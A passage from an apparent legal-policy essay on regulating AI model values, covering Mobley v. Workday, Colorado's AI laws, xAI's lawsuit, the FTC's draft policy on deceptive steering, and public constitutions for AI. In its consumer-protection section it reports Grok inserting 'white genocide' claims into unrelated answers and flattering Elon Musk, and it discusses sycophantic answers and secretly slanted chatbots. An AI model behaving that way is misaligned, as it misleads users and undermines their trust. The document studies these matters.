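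American law settles part of this choice. An employer must justify a method that produces a gap in selection rates, but the gap alone doesn't make the method illegal. The law therefore allows a larger gap when the tool predicts job performance well, and judges have to decide how well it must predict.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software firm Workday. He got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In 2023 he sued Workday in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

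In July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers, the employers. If that theory holds, a developer can't avoid disparate impact claims by pointing out that its customers did the hiring.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, perhaps millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). At this stage, Mobley had to meet only "the low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The claims share the question of whether Workday's recommendation system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination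 Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had read the law that way, HR Dive reports. Lin's court disagreed and, on 6 July 2026, refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. It had also kept Mobley's claims under California law in the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages older people.

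In June 2026 a judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so Mobley's lawyers will have to prove any disparity by other means. Injury lawsuits often expose a company's internal tests, but a developer that tests for bias through its lawyers may be able to keep the results secret.

The federal government has turned against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on AI, which it later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though the order doesn't stop private citizens from suing.

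### What European law adds

EU equality law covers indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, but it has no four-fifths threshold. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The rules on age cover job applicants, so Workday's argument that applicants aren't covered would fail in Europe. Unlike the AI Act, these rules also let a rejected applicant sue, though normally the claim is against the employer and not the software's provider.

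European judges have sometimes put equality ahead of accurate prediction. Insurers used to charge young women less than young men for car insurance because the women had fewer accidents. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this. A developer whose model sets insurance prices in the EU therefore can't use a customer's sex to make prices more accurate, even if the developer would prefer to allow it in the model's spec.

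### Colorado's first law

Mobley could sue only after years of rejections. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, to make companies look for discrimination in advance. It covered AI that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" and disclose those risks. Businesses using the systems had to assess their impact and notify the people affected, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

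The definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which suggests that lawmakers meant to enforce existing standards. It also exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so an employer could presumably have used AI to find more women to invite to apply.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act while expressing "reservations" about its effect on innovation, and Attorney General Phil Weiser later called it "really problematic". The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

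### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On 9 April 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) treats Grok as a high-risk system under the law, because recruiters can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it in loan decisions. xAI's main argument is that the law compels speech, because it would force the company to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and have Grok promote the state's views on racial justice. xAI also says the law is vague, regulates business outside Colorado, and denies people equal protection by favouring one kind of discrimination.

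According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, xAI argues that each way of complying, such as further reinforcement learning to neutralise bias, would change what Grok expresses.

xAI's complaint opens by warning that whoever aligns the dominant models can "quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". People who want the public to have a say in model values could make the same warning about xAI. The company argues that developers should pursue objective truth without state interference, but xAI would still decide what objectivity requires.

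The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI. Relying only on equal protection, the department argued that the law compelled discrimination, because a company worried about disparate impact would adjust its system by race and sex, and that the diversity exemption authorised further discrimination. Businesses would have to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness" until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", according to a passage quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) was blunter in a press release, saying that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", meaning diversity, equity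 and inclusion.

Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in requesting a pause instead of defending the law, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Weiser may not investigate or penalise violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

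### A replacement in two weeks

Lawmakers introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The first law never took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry.

Colorado's new law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell their customers what an automated decision-making system is for, the kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations, and how a person should review its output. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a business must notify people when it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the business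 has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can have false data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado, whether or not AI is involved. The new law doesn't create a new right to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and customer in cases under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that require one company to cover the liability for another company's discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A software vendor in Workday's position therefore couldn't use its contracts to pass all the risk to employers.

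The lawsuit is still open. EPIC, which supports state regulation, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser scheduled a hearing on draft rules for 26 October. By mid-November, the court's docket showed no request for an injunction or ruling on the constitutional claims. If nothing changes, the new law will take effect in January while the court's order still prevents Weiser from enforcing it.

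### A public norm or a contested ideology?

Supporters of the first law can say that it did what advocates of public authorship want. An elected legislature told developers to respect a norm of equal treatment that has been in American statute since 1964. A company that dislikes the norm can campaign against it, but it has no more right to exempt its model than Duke Power had to exempt its diploma requirement. Colorado required only reasonable care, and only against discrimination that was already unlawful.

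Opponents of Colorado's law can accept the norm against discrimination but reject the state's version of it. Nearly everyone opposes turning someone down because of her race, but far fewer agree that an employer does wrong when an honest test has unequal results, or that the state should excuse discrimination meant to increase diversity. In a post quoted by Rocky Mountain Voice, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon complained that the law made companies "have their algorithms make value judgments" and that it threatened "neutral tools".

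A hiring tool that makes mistakes will treat men and women unequally by some measure whenever their qualification rates differ. A developer that ignores this still decides by default which inequality the tool has. Abolishing disparate impact rules would therefore also be a value judgement, which counts against Dhillon's position.

xAI's appeal to truth is also weaker for hiring than for conversation. If Grok learned to score applicants from the records of a firm that preferred men, a man's high score would correctly predict what that firm would have done, but would be poor evidence of whether he could do the job. Removing the pattern wouldn't make Grok state anything false. The argument has more force where a model predicts something real, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a developer shifts one group's scores to equalise approvals.

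SB 24-205 probably didn't require such shifts, since adjusting scores by race is usually illegal. The Justice Department argues more persuasively that a nervous company might have made them anyway. The law used the word "unlawful" without saying which measure of fairness a developer should use or how large a gap it could leave. Weiser, an elected official, could have settled some of this in his rules, but the state replaced the law before he wrote any. So the norm had a democratic origin, but the law left open the choices that would have determined which applicants got the job.

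The federal government is attacking the old law on other grounds. In a July proposal that names the law, the Federal Trade Commission suggests that a company complying with such a law could deceive its users (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### How little of this reaches a chatbot's outlook

xAI described SB 24-205 as an attempt to embed the state's views in "the very fabric of AI systems". The law applied to Grok only because customers could use it for consequential decisions. A developer might have responded by retraining the whole model, which could have changed how it talked about race with everyone. But it could also have given recruiters a separate version with its own instructions, or forbidden them to use Grok for screening.

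Colorado's new law is narrower. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce output about an individual, but only when that output materially influences a decision about something like a job, a loan or a home. If a landlord has a chatbot rank prospective tenants and it marks down everyone with a foreign-sounding name, housing law already forbids him to act on the ranking, and the new law may require him to explain it. Neither law applies to the chatbot's answer if he asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants.

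## Does consumer protection law govern how models are steered?

A developer that sells a chatbot as a neutral assistant might break consumer protection law if the chatbot argues against immigration, even when this doesn't violate any discrimination law. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead people about what they sell, so a claim depends on whether the product differs from what the company led its customers to expect. The claimant doesn't need to have suffered an injury, a damaged reputation or a rejected job application.

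In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law for the US government, proposed applying that law to steering. A developer steers a model by deliberately shaping its outputs toward chosen objectives.

### When a business deceives its customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains:

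1. The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers do about the product, such as whether they buy it.

The company's motive is irrelevant. A false factual claim is the easiest case. Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent tests, and in 2025 it ordered Workado to stop making claims it couldn't support.

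Implied claims are harder to prove than express ones. Kraft once promoted the calcium in its cheese slices by advertising that each slice contained five ounces of milk, but processing removed roughly 30 per cent of the calcium in that milk. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements had implied something false about calcium. The FTC could rely on its own reading because the implication was reasonably clear. When an implication isn't clear, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the claim.

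Suppose researchers show 400 people an advertisement that calls a chatbot a "thinking partner", and show another 400 the same advertisement without the phrase. If 30 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second think the company is promising a chatbot with no political agenda, the phrase raised that share by about 18 percentage points. In a 1973 case about tyres, an appeals court suggested that misleading 10 or 15 per cent of buyers could be enough to make an advertisement deceptive, so the FTC would have a reasonable case.

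### What the FTC proposed

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to issue a statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI models. As the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) points out, the order left the agency little discretion. Under the order, the statement "must explain" when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

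In its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have stated or implied in their advertising that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore expect "truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*) and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological goal. In the FTC's view, a developer that steers its model toward such a goal without telling users is likely to deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

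The developer can avoid the problem by clearly disclosing that the model puts other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to correct the impression users would otherwise have, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough.

Hallucinations, the falsehoods that models produce by mistake, don't count as steering because they come from the limits of the technology. The FTC also accepts that users sometimes want something other than accuracy, such as entertainment, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. It exempts refusals to produce content that the Constitution clearly doesn't protect, along with limits that developers set for cybersecurity.

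The commissioners approved the draft for comment by two votes to none (FTC, 2026), though Congress designed the commission for five members. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version wouldn't bind companies by itself. Companies could learn from it how the agency reads Section 5 and what cases it might bring, but a court would have to decide whether that reading was right.

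### The immigration question as a consumer complaint

Suppose a developer's chatbot favours lower immigration whenever the subject comes up. Everything it says is true, but it leaves out the other side's best arguments. Whether this is deceptive depends on what the developer told its customers.

| What the developer does | Under the 1983 test | Under the FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Promises neutrality but secretly trains the model to favour lower immigration | Deceptive | Deceptive |
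| Promises only a "thinking partner" and secretly trains in the same slant | Depends on evidence of what users understood | Probably deceptive |
| Tells users prominently that the chatbot favours lower immigration | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Promises nothing specific, and the slant comes from its raters' tastes | Hard to call deceptive | Unclear, because nobody chose the slant |

The proposal matters most in the second case. In the third, the law does not restrict the developer's values, and a developer that openly favoured higher immigration would be just as safe legally.

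Publishing a spec might not be enough, because most users will never read a long document on a separate website. A clause in the terms of service has much the same weakness. A short notice beside political answers would be safer.

The test protects people as customers, not as voters. A slant is material if knowing about it would lead people to use a different chatbot, whether or not it changed anyone's vote. The test does not consider voters who have never used the chatbot, even if its slant changes the outcome of an election.

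### Why customers need to be told

There is a good argument for the FTC's proposal, and one of the proposal's critics accepts much of it. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues materially different objectives from the ones they reasonably expect. He also thinks the FTC is right about motive and fine print, and right to separate hallucinations from deliberate design.

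Competition does little to discourage a hidden slant in a chatbot. Users who find a chatbot slow or rude can switch to a better one, but they can't easily tell when it has left out an argument they have never heard. To choose between differently aligned models, as some opponents of public authorship would like, people also need to know how the models differ.

The disclosures that the FTC proposes would reach users, unlike the EU's Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. The FTC wouldn't have to approve the developer's principles.

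FDD, a foreign policy think tank, agrees in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue. It also wants companies to disclose their models' use of state-controlled sources. A user who asks about a foreign government would probably want to know if the answer relied on that government's own media.

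### Whose idea of accuracy?

The FTC has to decide what users expect without a disclosure before it can decide which objectives a developer must disclose. It decided that users expect accuracy and objectivity. An answer about immigration can be accurate and still reflect a value choice, and people disagree about what would make it objective.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models. The technical reason, according to the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), is that pretraining captures patterns in text, not the truth, so the FTC can't tell developers to go back to an earlier, unbiased version of a model.

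The FTC partly accepts this, acknowledging that models usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect them to. It also admits that the line between bias and acceptable design "may be difficult to draw". Sayyed objects that companies could be liable for crossing a line that the agency can't locate. The Lawyers' Committee adds that the FTC never defines an "unexpected objective".

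The draft's examples, which mention "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", aren't politically neutral either. Sayyed notes that undisclosed safety refusals also steer users away from what they want, yet the FTC exempts some of these refusals without analysing whether users expect them. He would apply one rule to every hidden objective and require evidence of users' expectations in each case.

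In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and after a later update it praised Elon Musk extravagantly. This is close to what the FTC describes, but Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration took any action against xAI. By contrast, Sayyed says the FTC's main evidence that developers distort facts is a Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

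The choice of baseline matters because only companies that depart from the FTC's idea of objectivity must warn customers that they do, and they may lose customers as a result. The ACLU (2026) warns that the government will use such a power to promote its own ideology. A future commission could equally decide that a chatbot's treatment of climate science or vaccines suppresses accuracy.

The FTC has a better claim than a developer to set a public standard. Congress gave the agency its powers, courts review its decisions, and it asked the public for comments. However, Congress never voted on what makes a chatbot objective, and the president had dictated part of the subject matter before anyone could comment. Abiri warns against consultations that change nothing, and this one will be hard to tell from those unless the final version responds to the objections.

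### What do people expect from a chatbot?

The FTC could make its choice of baseline less political by measuring what consumers believe. If most people surveyed expected a chatbot to stay neutral on immigration, the agency would be enforcing their expectation rather than its own. It would still have to decide whether that expectation was reasonable, but the public would have helped set the standard.

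Consumer protection law has not yet governed how models are steered. The main figure used to argue that it should apply is that users accept more than 90 per cent of AI outputs without checking them. Sayyed observes that this is evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not of what they think developers trained the chatbots to do. Users may well expect a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. He also regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, vague boasting that nobody takes literally. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, examined what the major developers promise and concluded that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have no viable basis for enforcement.

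The companies also promise different things. The FTC quotes xAI describing Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that consumers can see these differences and choose accordingly, which undermines the idea of a single industry-wide promise.

Civil rights groups also cite surveys in their responses to the FTC. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites a poll in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The ACLU cites a British survey in which 91 per cent wanted developers to treat people fairly. Both groups argue that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination.

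That argument is convincing for a hiring tool. But the surveys have the same weakness as the FTC's figure, because they measure what people want from AI, not what they believe it does. The Lawyers' Committee points to surveys showing that many Americans distrust AI, and people who already suspect a slant are harder to mislead. Nobody in the dispute has produced a survey asking users what objectives they think a particular chatbot has, which would be direct evidence.

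### How much can the government make a company disclose?

The US Constitution also limits the disclosure remedy. The Supreme Court generally lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. Sayyed thinks the FTC could ask for a factual description of a model's objectives, but would have a much weaker legal case if it made a company say that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. Many developers would reject that description.

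The ACLU goes further and compares a spec to a social network's moderation rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and said the government may not "un-bias" private speech. Sayyed is more cautious because the Court didn't decide whether training a model is also expression. Even under the ACLU's view, the government can regulate a model that ranks tenants, because choosing tenants is conduct.

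Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF prefer narrower disclosures, such as a standard sheet of technical facts or the system prompt. The company has already written the prompt, so publishing it wouldn't require any new statement about the company's beliefs. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89 per cent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Publishing the prompt would have exposed an instruction to argue for lower immigration. It wouldn't expose a slant that the developer had trained into the model, and training is probably the more effective way to hide one.

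### Can the FTC override state law?

In the most ambitious part of the draft, the FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. It names Colorado's AI law, even though the state has already dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, in the FTC's view, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could itself violate Section 5.

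Sayyed shows that this conflicts with the rest of the proposal. If disclosure cures deception, a company can obey both state and federal law by changing its model to comply with the state law and telling users that it has done so. A federal law normally displaces a state law only when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended.

A policy statement also has little power to displace anything. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission relied on its policy statement on internet freedom to order Comcast, a cable company, to change its practices. A federal appeals court threw the order out in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers. Public Knowledge, which cites the case, was on the losing side, having helped bring the original complaint against Comcast.

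Free-market groups share the FTC's concern about state rules but not its solution. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns that companies can't build fifty versions of a model, so the rules of a large state such as California can become national standards. R Street wants Congress to set a national framework and fears that the FTC will police speech. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argue that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if that regulator still burdens expression.

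EPIC uses Section 5 to argue against the proposal, because the section bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argues that discriminatory AI meets this test, because applicants rarely choose the software that screens them. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of harming shoppers with facial recognition that produced false matches, especially for women and people of colour. It would be odd for the FTC to punish one company for failing to check for bias and then warn others that correcting bias may be deceptive, though the case doesn't contradict the new proposal outright, since accurate matches would have solved the problem.

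Companies may respond to the draft even if a court would reject it. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the law firm Steptoe sensibly suggests that developers check whether their claims about accuracy match what they designed their models to optimise. But the Lawyers’ Committee fears that companies will weaken their protections against discrimination to avoid an expensive investigation.

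### Subpoenas, state officials and a lawsuit to stop development

The FTC is already investigating developers on other grounds. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency has announced no charges, but Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, so an agency can influence model values before proving that anyone broke the law.

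State attorneys general enforce similar laws of their own. Their clearest result concerns a measurable claim by Pieces Technologies, which sold software for summarising hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate, and in 2024 the company agreed to explain its accuracy claims and warn customers about the product's limits, without admitting wrongdoing.

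In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to apply consumer protection law to political opinions. He demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because he believed their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, so it is hard to see what evidence could have proved it false. Bailey left for a post at the FBI that September without suing.

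That December, dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. They warned that such answers might break state law and asked for safeguards and independent audits. The letter put public pressure on the companies but didn't bind them. The attorneys general also asked the companies to train models to flatter users less, which is a form of steering. Few users would call such training deceptive, which supports Sayyed's view that an undisclosed objective matters only if it defeats an expectation people actually have.

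Private groups have gone much further and asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and argue in part that the companies' own leaders have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

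The suit is weeks old and has changed nothing yet. California lets private parties seek an injunction under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may qualify. They would then have to persuade a judge that developing the models is unfair in the legal sense. If they succeeded, one court would have decided whether companies may build a technology that affects everyone, a strange result for anyone who wants the public to decide.

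### Europe's version

The EU's general law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the Directive, a practice is misleading if it deceives the average consumer, or hides information the consumer needs, and so is likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made. The Directive also lists practices that are always unfair, such as paying for favourable editorial coverage without telling readers. Having a chatbot recommend hotels because they had secretly paid its developer would probably break the Directive too.

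Italy has used consumer protection rules against hallucinations, which the FTC's draft does not cover. In June 2025, its competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the end of that year after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, which informed users better but did not change the model's values.

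The Directive's transactional decision requirement limits it much as materiality limits the American test. It covers practices that affect decisions such as whether to sign up for a chatbot, but not those that affect only how people vote. A developer that promised neutrality and secretly trained its model to oppose immigration could be liable in Europe, because the promise may have won it customers. A developer that made no promise would have a better defence, unless a court held that the average consumer needed to know about the political slant before signing up.

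## Should law regulate how values are chosen, or which values?

The laws described so far regulate a model's values only indirectly, through harms such as an injury, a damaged reputation, a lost job or a misled customer. A legislature could also regulate the values directly. It could pass procedural rules, which govern how developers choose, disclose and justify values and how other people can contest them, or substantive rules, which settle what values a model must or must not act on. A procedural rule might require a developer to publish and justify its policy on how its chatbot answers questions about immigration, while a substantive rule might require the chatbot to present both sides.

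The table lists nine options, with the procedural ones first. Each group runs roughly from light to heavy.

| Option | What a statute would require | Likely enforcer | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the spec** | The developer puts its spec and system prompts online | An AI or consumer regulator | The EU's Code of Practice, though only the AI Office receives the spec |
| **Reasons and change logs** | The developer announces each major change and explains it | The same regulator | The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms announce major changes to their terms and explain why they remove posts |
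| **Appeal** | People affected by a decision get an impartial review | An ombudsman or tribunal | Independent bodies that hear disputes over removed posts under the same Act |
| **Public consultation** | The developer publishes draft rules, takes comments and answers the main objections | A regulator, with review by courts | The procedure American agencies follow when they make rules |
| **Public constitution** | The model follows rules that a public body has adopted | A regulator that audits the model against the text | Australia's online safety codes, which industry drafts and a regulator registers |
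| **Ban on a behaviour** | The model must not do a listed thing | Market surveillance authorities | The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| **Rights catalogue** | The model respects a list of rights | Courts or a human rights body | Claude's first constitution, which borrowed voluntarily from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| **Obedience to law** | The model refuses to act illegally | The agency that licenses the use | California's rules for driverless cars |
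| **Prescribed viewpoints** | The model promotes or avoids particular opinions | A ministry or censor | China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" |

### What California and New York make developers publish

California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on advanced models, and both are about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of the risk assessment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1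 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

Neither law requires a developer to publish the principles its model follows. A company could describe its chatbot as a general assistant, list the forbidden uses and never mention how it handles politics. The laws come closest to addressing values in their definitions of risk. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that both laws refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

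Congress has passed no comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control, so it is mainly a safety bill too.

The EU's Code therefore requires developers to disclose the principles, but not to the public, while California requires them to publish documents that needn't contain the principles. A statute could easily combine the two by requiring developers to publish the principles. Kolt and colleagues propose something close to this, which would give outside researchers a right to see the spec and system prompt a developer actually uses, with trade secrets removed if necessary. The duty would mainly affect developers that don't already publish their specs.

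### Thin and thick legality

Publishing a spec would give a developer's rules some features of law. Abiri uses **thin legality** for the form of law, meaning public and stable rules that trained people apply consistently. **Thick legality** adds public authorship, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and a chance to object. OpenAI's public Model Spec has some thin legality but little thick legality, because OpenAI adopts it alone.

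Abiri expects thin legality to make people somewhat more willing to accept AI companies' power, although he thinks the effect is fragile without public authorship. One of his sources is an early version of a paper on a Chinese survey experiment. The published version, *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (Fu, Xu and Zhang, 2025), supports his view only in part.

In spring 2021, Fu, Xu and Zhang showed 1,040 urban Chinese adults four short stories about an imaginary Country W. In each story, the authorities tightened control over something: street vendors, firework sales, online television series or posts on internet forums. The researchers randomly varied four details:

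1. whether the authorities issued formal rules;
2. whether they published the rules;
3. whether they trained the people who enforced them;
4. whether someone affected by a decision got an explanation.

Enforcement had the same practical results in every version. In the television story, for example, a streaming platform always removed 20 series, a tenth of its catalogue. No court could review the decisions in any version. After each story, respondents rated the government's action on a scale from 0 to 3.

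Neither issuing rules nor publishing them had a significant effect on the ratings. Training the enforcers raised the average rating by about 0.1 points (0.15 standard deviations), and explaining the decision raised it by about 0.2 points (0.3 standard deviations). In a follow-up survey of 420 people, explanations helped just as much when the authorities had issued no formal rules.

Fu and colleagues conclude that legality alone can make power seem legitimate, because they reasonably treat training as a sign that officials apply the law accurately. On that reading, the benefit came from consistent enforcement, so a statute that only required developers to publish their specs would copy the part of the experiment that had no effect. The AI counterpart of a trained enforcer would be a model that reliably follows its spec.

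The television story is the closest to AI, because a platform applied a regulator's rules and a disappointed viewer asked why a series had been removed. Answering the viewer made a clear difference in that story, but training the reviewers did not. So a developer that wants acceptance would probably gain more by explaining refusals to the people it refuses than by publishing a long document.

Chinese respondents may differ from users elsewhere. Fu and colleagues doubt that legality would have the same effect in the United States, where earlier research found that lawfulness mattered little to people's views of the police and courts. The result on explanations is more likely to hold in other countries because it matches Tyler's findings on fair treatment.

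The experiment also gives a reason to distrust acceptance as a goal. Two of the stories were about censorship, and a courteous explanation made the censorship more acceptable even though no posts were restored. By contrast, publishing a model's rules lets outsiders check whether the model follows them, a benefit the survey couldn't measure.

### A constitution that the developer doesn't write

Thick legality requires someone other than the developer to adopt the rules. Abiri's main proposal, set out at length in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), is to keep Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles but have public institutions write the principles. Citizens would help write and interpret them.

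Such a constitution would state what the model is for and what it must never do. It would rank values that conflict, set conditions for exceptions, and specify who may depart from the rules and how they must justify it. A legislature might ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to hear from opposing sides and then draft the text. The legislature or an agency would then have to adopt the panel's proposals or explain publicly why it hadn't.

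Abiri would require a public constitution only for systems that significantly affect what people can say and see, their access to opportunities, or official decisions. Publication and registration might be enough for other systems. A developer with users in many countries could follow a common set of rules with local additions, since few people would accept a single text for the whole world.

Australia already uses a milder version of this arrangement for online safety. Industry associations draft codes and invite public comments, and a government commissioner decides whether to register the codes. If a code is inadequate, the commissioner can impose a standard instead. The codes deal with harmful material such as child abuse images, not political balance, and the public can only comment on them. Still, they show that a regulator can supervise rules for private services without drafting every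 line.

The harder part comes after adoption, when the constitution has to be applied. Suppose it requires chatbots to be even-handed on political questions, and a user asks for a campaign speech against immigration. The model could write the speech, as it would for the other side, write it but add the opposing arguments, or refuse. Caputo quotes H.L.A. Hart on why rule-makers can't settle such cases in advance. They have "relative ignorance of fact", because they can't foresee every situation, and "relative indeterminacy of aim", because they haven't decided what they would want in those they didn't foresee. If the developer fills these gaps alone, it regains much of its old power. A statute would therefore need to name a body that decides disputed cases and publishes its reasons.

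### When developers asked the public

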